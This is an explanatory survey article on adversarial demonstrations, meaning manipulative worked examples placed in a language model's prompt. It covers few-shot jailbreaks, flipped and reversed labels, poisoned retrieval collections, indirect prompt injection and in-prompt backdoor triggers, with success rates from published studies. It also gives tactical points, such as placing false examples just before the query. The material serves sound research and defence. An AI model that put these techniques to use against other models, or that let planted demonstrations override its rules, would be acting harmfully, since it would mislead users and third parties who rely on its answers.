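# Adversarial demonstrations and prompt-based manipulation of language models

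## How examples in a prompt change what a language model does

An adversarial demonstration is a worked example placed in a language model's prompt to make the model answer wrongly or harmfully. The method exploits models' useful ability to follow examples. Given a few inputs with their answers, a model will often treat the next input the same way, and it can do so even when the examples are bad. The attacker needs only a way to get text into the prompt, and does not have to break into the model or retrain it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, use the term more broadly to include examples meant to make a model safer.

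A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The prompt is everything the model receives before it begins to answer, including instructions, documents, earlier conversation and the question. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine which probabilities the model assigns for a given prompt. They are set during training and do not change during ordinary use.

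### A prompt with worked examples

Here is a complete prompt for sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a sentence expresses a good or a bad opinion:

```
Sentence: The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us. Sentiment: Negative
Sentence: We laughed from the first scene to the last. Sentiment: Positive
Sentence: The battery gave out after two days. Sentiment: Negative
Sentence: Every room had a view of the sea. Sentiment:
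```

The first three lines are demonstrations, which researchers also call shots. The last line is the query, and the model has to supply the missing word. No line states the task, but the demonstrations show what the model should judge and which two words count as answers. The layout follows a template from *Structured Prompting* (2022).

Written generally, such a prompt is a list of *k* pairs followed by a query:

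(x1, y1), (x2, y2), …, (xk, yk), xq

Each x is an input and each y is its label. The model's prediction is whichever allowed label y has the highest value of

P(y | x1, y1, …, xk, yk, xq; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. These stay the same from one prompt to the next, and only the pairs and the query change. Someone who writes even a few of the pairs therefore has a hand in the prediction, with no access to θ at all.

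Learning a task from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) contrasted it with fine-tuning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on thousands of labelled examples, which changes its weights. The researchers tested GPT-3 with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one (one-shot) and with as many as fit within its 2,048-token limit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Demonstrations also tended to help larger models more.

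According to Brown and colleagues, one advantage of few-shot prompting is that a model is less likely to learn the quirks of a large but narrow training set. The drawback is that when a prompt contains only a dozen examples, each one matters, and someone who writes three of them supplies a quarter of the task-specific data.

Demonstrations can even specify a rule that the model could not have encountered before. One prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) consists of twelve lines of invented words, where words ending in "-om" are labeled "quil" and words ending in "-ak" are labeled "zorp". The model's training contains nothing about what "quil" means, so only the demonstrations can indicate the right answer. In the sentiment prompt, the model can use both the demonstrations and what it already associates with the words "Positive" and "Negative". In *Larger Language Models Do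 In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) separated these two influences. In some prompts they swapped the labels in the demonstrations, so that the pairs contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words, and in others they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar".

The choice of examples can matter even when their labels are correct. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) reports an experiment with two pools of ten labelled examples per task. The examples in one pool were compatible with several rules, while those in the other pointed much more clearly to a single rule. The researchers drew two, four or eight examples from one pool or the other and kept the test questions the same. On both tasks and with both Qwen models tested, the clearer pool gave higher accuracy, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples increased. The experiment did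 not involve an attack and covered only two tasks, but it suggests that someone who selects demonstrations without falsifying any has some control over how often the model is right.

### Induction heads

Part of the mechanism is known. Most language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which complete the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B]. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with information about the token before it. The induction head uses those marks to find the token that followed the previous A, and raises that token's probability. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat" more likely. This works for any A and B, including nonsense words. Literal copying cannot determine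 the label in the sentiment prompt, because "Sentiment:" comes before both labels, but Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar heads also match more loosely, so that an input resembling an earlier one tends to get a similar continuation.

Researchers disagree about how much of in-context learning induction heads explain. Olsson and colleagues found that disabling these heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights. They found that accuracy with ten demonstrations depended mainly on a different type, function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the demonstrations illustrate. When they left those heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than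 a billion weights reduced accuracy about as much as removing heads at random. Much of the disagreement comes from measurement, since Olsson and colleagues tracked how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks. Induction heads are best regarded as one copying mechanism among others, and perhaps as a precursor to function vector heads, since Yin and Steinhardt saw many of the latter start out as induction heads during training.

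### Roles and safety training

A model trained only on large collections of text will continue whatever text it gets. The models behind chat products are trained further on conversations in which each message is labelled with a role. The usual roles are system, for standing instructions from whoever runs the service; user, for the person asking; and assistant, for the model's replies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, adds a developer role for firms that build applications on the model and a tool role for the output of programs such as a web search. It ranks OpenAI's own fixed rules first, followed by system, developer and user messages, and gives no independent authority to assistant messages, tool output or quoted text. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a reorganised version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial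 AI*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared that version with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking essentially unchanged.

Demonstrations fit awkwardly into this scheme. OpenAI lets developers submit assistant messages that the model never produced, so a demonstration can enter the prompt disguised as an earlier exchange, with x as the user's message and y as the model's supposed reply. The scheme also ranks instructions, and a demonstration is not an instruction. It can shift the probabilities of the next words even if it has no authority. The 2025 document tells the model not to let lower-ranking content, including its own earlier messages, affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model follows this rule.

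Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. A prompt that gets the model to comply anyway is a jailbreak, but a prompt can also change a model's usual behaviour without being one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults such as tone, which they can. Using three demonstrations in a brisk style to make the model brisk is an ordinary use of the product. Demonstrations become a problem when they get the model to break a hard rule.

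They sometimes can, because safety training is incomplete. OpenAI gives two reasons that bear on this: training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently somewhere new. Wei, Wang and colleagues express the incompleteness as a formula. They treat the model's distribution over responses, P, as a mixture

P = λ·P_H + (1 − λ)·P_S

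in which P_H produces harmful responses, P_S produces safe ones, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the harmful part. Safety training pushes λ down. They think it unrealistic to expect exactly zero, given the complexity of language and the toxic text in the training data. On this account harmful demonstrations need not teach the model anything new, since they only have to shift weight towards responses it could already give. The split into two clean parts is an assumption made for the sake of a proof, and nobody has found it inside a network, but it does make clear why a model that nearly always refuses may still be open to persuasion by example.

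### Wrong answers and harmful answers

Attackers use demonstrations for two purposes. One is to make the model answer an ordinary question wrongly, for example by classifying a complaint as praise or marking a fraudulent message as genuine. The other is to make the model answer a request it should refuse. An attacker who asks for dangerous instructions normally wants them to be correct, so a successful jailbreak can be more harmful when the model is more capable.

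Wrong classifications and jailbreaks also harm different people. A wrong classification harms whoever relies on it, often someone who never saw the prompt. In a jailbreak, the user is often the attacker, and the harm falls on third parties.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2025 when it listed execution errors, such as an incorrect dose of medication, separately from harmful instructions. The October 2026 list, as Mowshowitz reports it, instead separates manipulation by third parties, failures that originate in the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Because this list sorts problems by who causes them, adversarial demonstrations count as harmful instructions when a user writes them to get forbidden material, but as third-party manipulation when an outsider slips them into a document.

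### Who can write the examples

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants and what the attacker can see and change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, organises its taxonomy of attacks along these lines. A summary in the OECD's *Policy Navigator* lists the attacker's goals, access and knowledge as the main headings. Access matters most for attacks involving demonstrations, and an attacker can have it in four obvious ways.

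Any user of a chat product can paste invented questions and answers ahead of the real request. Users seldom gain anything by tricking a model into answering their own ordinary questions wrongly, so their main aim is a jailbreak. In the attack that Wei, Wang and colleagues describe, the demonstrations show compliance with other harmful requests, which may be unrelated to the attacker's own, and the attacker can reuse the same set for new requests. Users are at a disadvantage when a chat product doesn't let them submit messages under the assistant's role, because they then have to imitate a dialogue inside a single message.

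An application developer can write real assistant messages and put the same demonstrations before every customer's question, usually without customers seeing them. A dishonest developer can use this to slant a whole service, for instance by making a product adviser consistently rate one brand above the others, or to run a service that supplies what the model ought to refuse. The developer could often just give an instruction to the same effect, so demonstrations are most useful where the model would reject the instruction. Developers are equally well placed to use demonstrations for defence, and Wei, Wang and colleagues had them insert examples of refusal before each user's request.

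Many applications keep a collection of labelled examples and select a few for each query, rather than using a fixed set of demonstrations. In the formulation of *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026), a scoring function compares the query with every stored example, and the *K* examples with the highest scores go into the prompt. The score usually reflects similarity of wording or meaning. A person with write access to the collection could therefore change some labels, or add an entry worded like the questions they want to affect. The altered entry would do nothing until a similar question arrived, so the damage would be targeted and hard to notice. It could continue to affect many users until somebody cleaned the collection. The most likely result is wrong answers on a chosen subject, though if the collection holds sample conversations, the attacker could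 also insert harmful replies.

A model that browses the web or summarises email takes in text from strangers, so an attacker can plant manipulative text for it to read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and OpenAI mentions malicious instructions hidden in a website as a way for a third party to mislead a model. Planted text can contain demonstrations as well as commands. This kind of attacker has the least control, since they may not know what else is in the prompt or whether the model will ever open the page, and their text arrives in a part of the prompt that has no authority. But they can reach users who asked innocent questions, and the result may be a false summary or, where the model can act on the user's behalf, an action the user never wanted.

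Researchers commonly score all of these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. Wei, Wang and colleagues, for example, reported a rate of 81% for their harmful demonstrations against GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests. Models can also fail without an attack when they receive out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data developers used to train or tune the model and which nobody chose in order to cause an error.

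## Examples with wrong labels

The simplest way to tamper with a demonstration is to change its label. In the sentiment prompt above, an attacker could label the complaint about cold soup "Positive". One of the first large experiments on wrong labels suggested that this would do little harm.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models the same questions with no demonstrations, with sixteen correctly labelled demonstrations, and with sixteen whose labels were drawn at random from the allowed set. They used 26 datasets (16 classification and 10 multiple-choice) and six language models, ranging in size from 774 million weights to 175 billion (GPT-3). They ran each model with two methods, which is why they count twelve models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes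 the input most probable. They had the resources to test the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. But random labels are often right, about half the time when there are two possible labels, so they add noise without forming a contrary rule. On nine of the datasets, Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in learning from demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit on multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

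Other changes lowered scores more. Scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points when the researchers replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, and by 5 to 16 points under the direct method when they used random English words as labels. When the demonstrations didn't pair inputs with labels, models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which answers are allowed and how to lay them out, and that the model learns which answer belongs to which input during its original training. They argued that models do not, in the strict sense, learn new tasks from a prompt.

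Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label experiment and reached a different conclusion. They measured both accuracy and the probability the model gave to the right label, using prompts with anywhere from no examples to as many as would fit. When a model could do the task, random labels almost always lowered that probability. For LLaMa-2-70B, their largest model, this happened on all nine tasks. Accuracy often didn't reveal the effect, because a model can give the right label a much lower probability and still rank it first. Kossen and colleagues also pointed out that the earlier experiment mostly stopped at sixteen demonstrations, included only one model above 20 billion parameters, and may have included tasks on which the models were close to guessing. To test whether models can learn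 something that was certainly not in their training data, they took private messages between two of their team members and asked the models which of the two had written each one. All but one of the models beat chance.

Random labels are also a weak attack. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced their small effect, then gave all eight demonstrations the same label and asked about an input from the other class. Six models of up to 8 billion parameters answered at most 12% of these questions correctly, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B still scored 42% when seven of the eight labels agreed, but 0% when all eight did. This fits Min and colleagues' finding about allowed answers, since random labels normally leave both label words in the prompt, while using the same label throughout removes one.

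### Reversed labels

An attacker can also reverse every label, so that the demonstrations consistently follow a false rule. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested this on six two-label tasks, with sixteen demonstrations per class in each prompt. They swapped a growing share of the labels, from none to all, and scored the answers to 100 test questions per task against the true labels.

With two allowed labels, any answer that is wrong by the true labels is right by the reversed ones, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. Measured against the true labels, a model that applied the reversed rule perfectly would score 0%, and one that normally gets 80% right but now reverses each answer would score 20%. A model could score near 50% by guessing, or by following the demonstrations on half of the questions and ignoring them on the rest. In either case, it no longer reliably uses the ordinary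 meaning of the labels, but it hasn't adopted the reversed one. Only a score clearly below 50% shows that the model follows the demonstrations more often than the ordinary meaning.

When the labels in the demonstrations were swapped, accuracy fell below 50% for the largest models in Google's PaLM family and in InstructGPT and Codex, which OpenAI developed from GPT-3 to follow instructions and write code. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels swapped to 22.5% with all of them swapped, and PaLM went as low as 31%. GPT-3 fell no lower than about 50%, and the small models in the other three families changed little. The researchers concluded that the ability to override a label's meaning emerges with scale. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports that wrong labels also misled larger models more in tests of other base and chat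 models, which used sixteen demonstrations.

Kossen and colleagues dispute the sharp distinction between small and large models. In their tests, smaller models also changed their predictions, and accuracy on the reversed labels rose well above chance. But predictions stayed less certain under reversed labels than under ordinary ones, and this gap had levelled off by the time the prompt was full. Order also mattered. After equal numbers of ordinary and reversed examples, predictions favoured whichever kind came last, which suggests that if an attacker can include only a few false examples, they would work best just before the question.

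Instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, seems to make models less likely to follow wrong labels. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Flan-PaLM was better at learning invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size, but no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance when every label was reversed. The researchers inferred that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on what words mean more than its ability to learn from examples. However, they compared models from only one family, and text-davinci-002, which followed reversed labels closely, was also trained on instructions. They left out InstructGPT because they did not know how else it differed from GPT-3.

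Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a way to restore label-following. They trained Flan-PaLM further on prompts from 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the natural labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to infer the task from the demonstrations. The training included no reversed labels. In the test, an answer counted as correct if it matched the reversed label, so here 100% means full following. Scores rose by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 points for the one with 62 billion, and 34.0 points for the one with 540 billion. The instruction-tuned models had started far below 50%, so these gains only brought the average to around chance, though the symbol-tuned models did much better on some datasets. The smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts, with instructions and natural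 labels, fell from 63.9% to 57.6%. Training that helps a model pick up an unusual labelling scheme presumably also makes it easier to mislead with false labels.

### Small models and recent tests

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models cannot reverse their labels. The experiment covered eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight tasks with up to eight demonstrations. Its key measure is the "semantic override rate", the share of answers that match both the true label and the label implied by the reversed demonstrations. The rate was exactly zero for every model on every task.

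That result follows from the definition. Reversed demonstrations always call for a label other than the true one, so no answer can match both, and a model that followed them perfectly would also have an override rate of zero. The accuracy figures are more informative. These are for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with eight demonstrations and marked against the true labels:

| Model | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
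|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 81.6% |

By the standard of the 2023 experiment, the base Llama model did override the labels' meaning. It gave the reversed label in 62.6% of its usable answers after eight demonstrations, compared with 32 demonstrations in the earlier work. On a hate-speech task, the same model fell to 34.6% and Qwen2.5-7B to 36.4%, but Gemma-3-4B barely moved on SST-2. Size explains little of the variation between models. The base Llama model lost more accuracy than its instruction-tuned version on four of the five two-label tasks, which agrees with the PaLM comparison. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the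 paper's title makes, that small models do not reliably reverse labels when they see only a few examples.

More examples can help a model learn reassigned labels. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reassigned the three labels of a financial sentiment task, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B adopted the new assignment when given many more demonstrations. Fine-tuning still works better on some tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. Prompting alone did very poorly on it, and fine-tuning did much better.

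A test from November 2026 compares four sizes of one family. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the researchers gave base versions of Qwen3 twelve demonstrations and measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations call for minus that of the other label. They ran each prompt once with ordinary labels and once with the labels exchanged, and so could split the margin into a part R that follows the demonstrations and a part P that follows the meaning of the words:

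ordinary margin = R + P

reversed margin = R − P

In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, R was 1.07 and P was 1.10, so the two nearly cancelled and the reversed margin was −0.03. In the model with 8 billion weights, R was 3.90 and P was 2.85. The reversed margin was therefore 1.05, which means the model typically favoured the demonstrated label by a factor of nearly three. Both parts grew with size, but R grew faster. Scale therefore seems to matter, though here the change was gradual and came at much smaller sizes than the 2023 experiment would suggest. In the model with 4 billion weights, instruction tuning multiplied both parts by about 2.5 and hardly altered their ratio, so the loss of label-following in Flan-PaLM may not be general. These recent tests did not include the far larger models behind the leading commercial products, and how those respond to reversed labels remains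 unclear.

### Where the wrong answer forms

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examines the internal computations of models to find out how false labels affect their output. The study used fourteen classification datasets and up to forty demonstrations. Within each prompt, all inputs of a given class had the same false label. With forty such demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correctly labelled ones. With random labels, the gap was 15 points. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J's preference for the particular false label in the demonstrations doubled as their number rose from zero to forty. GPT-J was therefore copying the pattern, since its errors would have been spread over all the wrong labels if the demonstrations had only made it less accurate.

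A transformer processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds to a running internal state. Normally the software turns only the final state into scores for the next token. The researchers applied the same conversion after every layer, a technique called the logit lens:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, LayerNorm rescales it, and W_U is the matrix that produces one score per token. The output is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

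In the early layers, correct and false demonstrations led to similar accuracy. After what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones. The critical layer was between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J, on all but two datasets, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers to prompts with false demonstrations than running the whole model did, on every dataset but one. The researchers call this overthinking.

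They then switched off parts of the later layers by setting their outputs to zero. Given false demonstrations, GPT-J averaged 37.4% when intact, 47.7% with the later layers switched off, and 47.6% with only the attention heads in those layers switched off. Switching off only the MLPs, the other main component of each layer, gave 38.0%. Nearly all of the damage in GPT-J thus came from late attention heads, and removing them lowered the average on correct demonstrations by only about one point. The effect was weaker in other models. Removing the late heads raised GPT2-XL's average by about four points and slightly lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's.

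To find the particular heads, Halawi and colleagues looked for "false induction heads", a variant of the induction heads described earlier. These heads attend to the labels of earlier demonstrations, especially those whose inputs belong to the same class as the query, and make the model more likely to output those labels. The researchers ranked heads by how strongly they attended in this way on a toy task of sorting objects into plants, sports and animals. Switching off the top five heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by an average of 38.9% over the fourteen real datasets. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the heads using only the toy task, so the result is good evidence that the heads have a general function. However, more than 60% of the gap remained, and the reduction was about 15% when only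 half of the labels were false.

Later work supports this account of timing better than it supports removing heads as a fix. When Liu gave every demonstration the same label, the logit lens found the right answer in Llama-3.2-1B's middle layers nearly 100% of the time, but 0% of the time by layer 14 of 16. In Pythia-1B, Liu switched off the heads that pushed hardest towards the wrong label, but the wrong answers persisted and accuracy on balanced prompts fell. Inserting the outputs that four heads had produced on a balanced prompt closed 87.6% of the gap. A small group of heads can apparently carry enough information to correct the answer even when no single head is responsible for the error.

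### Obedience or error

Users are entitled to decide what their labels mean, even though all of these experiments can count the true label as the right answer. A clinic sorting patients' messages might want "Positive" for every report of a positive test, however bad the news. Someone who reverses all the labels in a prompt may want something similar, and a model that follows the reversed labels is doing what few-shot prompting is for. On this view, text-davinci-002's score of 22.5% is a sign of skill, and Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues describe overriding as an ability.

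Halawi and colleagues tested one version of this objection. If a model simply learned new names for the classes, reversed "Positive" and "Negative" labels should look the same under the logit lens as the neutral labels "A" and "B". Instead, the intermediate layers predicted the true label more often than chance with the ordinary words, but not with "A" and "B". The ordinary meaning of the words therefore plays a part in the computation. This does not fully answer the objection, because a person who knowingly uses a reversed code might also think of the ordinary answer first and then translate it.

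The behaviour of models is stronger evidence. A model that had taken the labels as redefined should apply the new definition consistently, yet even text-davinci-002 gave the true label on more than a fifth of the questions, and many models were near 50%. Kossen and colleagues also tried prompts that stated the reversal, which helped at first but made no difference once there were enough demonstrations. A user who sincerely wants reversed labels can therefore get an unreliable classifier, even after explaining what the labels mean.

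Obedience to the user does not explain why a model follows one wrong demonstration when the rest are correct, because a user who gives seven examples of addition and one of multiplication is not asking for multiplication. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used tasks that a model can solve only from the demonstrations, such as working out which arithmetic operation connects the numbers, and corrupted one demonstration in each prompt. Across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. It fell even when there were seven correct demonstrations and only one wrong one. On the arithmetic task, when the corruption turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the new answer matched the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

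Whether a model fails by following a wrong label depends on who wrote the label and what the person relying on the answer wants. Following the label is correct if that person chose it deliberately, but a failure if it is an honest mistake. Halawi and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced programmer who wants working code, but whose flawed code leads a code-writing model to produce more flawed code. Following is also a failure when an outsider has altered the labels, for instance in a shared collection of examples, because the people who depend on the classifications never agreed to the new meaning. The prompt can look exactly the same whether the labels were written honestly or dishonestly, so a model cannot tell from the labels alone. It needs some further indication, such as a trustworthy instruction that the labels have an unusual meaning.

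## Examples that carry a misleading pattern or a trigger word

Demonstrations can mislead a model even when every label in them is correct. Suppose all the positive reviews in a sentiment prompt are about comedies and all the negative ones are about thrillers. A model could learn to classify reviews by genre instead of opinion, and would then misjudge a negative review of a comedy. The correlation between genre and label is spurious, because genre matches the label in the demonstrations but does not determine it.

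An attacker can also create such a feature on purpose by adding an odd word, called a trigger, to some of the examples and giving all of those examples the same label. The attacker wants the model to give that label to any later input containing the trigger and to treat all other inputs normally. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with a model's training data or weights, but with demonstrations they can plant one through the prompt alone.

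*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested look-alike examples, spurious correlations and triggers on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as part of a broad assessment that also covered privacy, toxicity and unfamiliar writing styles. Much stronger models have since replaced the March 2023 versions it tested, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparisons between conditions are still useful.

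### Look-alike examples

Wang and colleagues tested whether a demonstration misleads a model when it closely resembles the question but has a different answer. They used counterfactual examples, which are inputs edited just enough to change the right answer. Such examples might mislead a model because language models tend to repeat text from the prompt, and a model that matched inputs by their wording would copy the demonstration's label.

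Two of their six tasks involved natural language inference, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies, or entails, the hypothesis. The other four asked a yes-or-no question about the grammar of an artificial sentence, such as whether it contains an adjective. Each model answered with no demonstrations, with only the counterfactual of the test input, with 16 random demonstrations, and with those 16 followed by the counterfactual. The figures are accuracies:

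| Task | Model | None | Counterfactual only | 16 random | 16 random, then counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, edited premise | GPT-3.5 | 74% | 90% | 83% | 85% |
| | GPT-4 | 90% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Inference, edited hypothesis | GPT-3.5 | 75% | 88% | 84% | 88% |
| | GPT-4 | 90% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Form of the main verb | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 57% | 51% | 61% |
| | GPT-4 | 62% | 84% | 76% | 86% |
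| Presence of an adjective | GPT-3.5 | 55% | 100% | 81% | 92% |
| | GPT-4 | 81% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| "Control" construction | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 53% | 52% | 84% |
| | GPT-4 | 53% | 91% | 54% | 87% |
| Irregular past tense | GPT-3.5 | 63% | 91% | 56% | 86% |
| | GPT-4 | 82% | 96% | 89% | 94% |

The counterfactual helped GPT-3.5 in every comparison. It made almost no difference to GPT-4 on the inference tasks, where GPT-4 already scored about 90%, but it helped GPT-4 on all four grammar tasks. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models understood how the two texts differed.

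The gains on the grammar tasks may overstate this understanding. These tasks have only yes and no answers, and the counterfactual's answer is always the opposite of the right one, so a model that noticed this could just give the opposite answer. The results rule out simple copying, which would have scored zero on those tasks. Every counterfactual in the experiment was correctly labeled, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker gives one a false label.

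### Correct labels with a misleading pattern

To study spurious correlations, Wang and colleagues used HANS, a set of inference questions designed to catch models that rely on superficial features. In one of its patterns, which they call "Verb", the premises look alike, but the answer depends on the meaning of the verb that introduces a clause. For example, "The nurse knew that the boys slept" entails "The boys slept", while "The nurse believed that the boys slept" does not.

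The researchers combined eight examples of a pattern, all labeled "entails", with eight ordinary inference examples that had the opposite label. All 16 labels were correct, but within the prompt the pattern always went with "entails". They then tested the model on 2,000 new examples of the pattern, half of which were entailments. They also repeated the experiment with the labels swapped.

A model that adopted the false rule would give the same answer to nearly everything. Its overall accuracy would then approach 50%, and there would be a wide gap between its accuracies on the two classes:

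gap = |accuracy on entailments − accuracy on non-entailments|

The table shows accuracy for three of the six patterns, with the gap in percentage points in brackets.

| Pattern | Model | No demonstrations | Pattern goes with "entails" | Pattern goes with "does not entail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause under a verb | GPT-3.5 | 59% (81) | 56% (86) | 78% (30) |
| | GPT-4 | 58% (84) | 67% (66) | 51% (98) |
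| Added adverb | GPT-3.5 | 57% (85) | 54% (92) | 80% (39) |
| | GPT-4 | 85% (29) | 80% (39) | 97% (5) |
| Relative clause (subsequence) | GPT-3.5 | 91% (10) | 83% (23) | 90% (6) |
| | GPT-4 | 95% (9) | 100% (1) | 100% (0) |

Most of GPT-4's bias was present before it saw any demonstrations, and the misleading ones made it worse. Without demonstrations, its accuracy on the two classes differed by 84 points. With the misleading ones, the gap was 98 points and the average accuracy was 51%. Wang and colleagues single out this second result and describe the predictions as totally biased. Since the classes were the same size, the accuracy on each follows from the average and the gap. GPT-4 got about 100% of one class right in both cases, while its accuracy on the other fell from about 16% to about 2%.

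The same demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 19 points. The two models probably started with opposite biases, GPT-3.5 towards "entails" and GPT-4 towards "does not entail", so shifting both in the same direction corrected GPT-3.5's bias and exaggerated GPT-4's. If so, an attacker who uses this method has to know the target model's existing bias.

On the other four patterns, GPT-4 scored 99% or 100% with either set of demonstrations. GPT-3.5's score dropped more often, though usually by only a few points. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead in this way. They also say that passive sentences can mislead both models, but GPT-4 scored 100% on those in every condition. The experiment is weak evidence for an attack, but it gives more support to the idea that unrepresentative examples can add to a model's existing errors.

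### Trigger words and sentences

Triggers had a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues used SST-2, the set of sentences from film reviews, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt, and tried to make the models call negative reviews positive. They used four triggers: a meaningless two-letter token, a harmless sentence about watching a film, a particular sentence structure, and a rewrite in the style of the Bible.

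They arranged the demonstrations in three ways:

- **Mixed reviews, half with the trigger (set-up 1).** The researchers drew 16 reviews at random, added the trigger to eight and labelled those eight positive. Some of the eight were positive anyway, and some of the untouched reviews were positive too, so the trigger was only one of the things that went with the label.
- **Negative reviews, half with the trigger (set-up 2).** All 16 reviews were negative. Eight kept their correct label, and the other eight received the trigger and the label "positive". Here only the trigger separates the two labels.
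- **Every review with the trigger (set-up 3).** All 16 reviews had the trigger and the label "positive", leaving no ordinary example for comparison.

A successful backdoor needs both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. Here, the attack success rate is the share of reviews containing the trigger that the model classifies as positive, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test reviews that it classifies correctly. A model that classified every review as positive would have an attack success rate of 100%, but it would also misclassify every ordinary negative review, and its owner would soon notice.

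The attack success rates were as follows:

| Arrangement | Model | Token | Sentence | Structure | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reviews, half with the trigger | GPT-3.5 | 17% | 9% | 7% | 12% |
| | GPT-4 | 11% | 38% | 21% | 19% |
| Negative reviews, half with the trigger | GPT-3.5 | 30% | 22% | 10% | 21% |
| | GPT-4 | 89% | 97% | 32% | 35% |
| Every review with the trigger | GPT-3.5 | 55% | 34% | 14% | 29% |
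| | GPT-4 | 71% | 73% | 46% | 54% |

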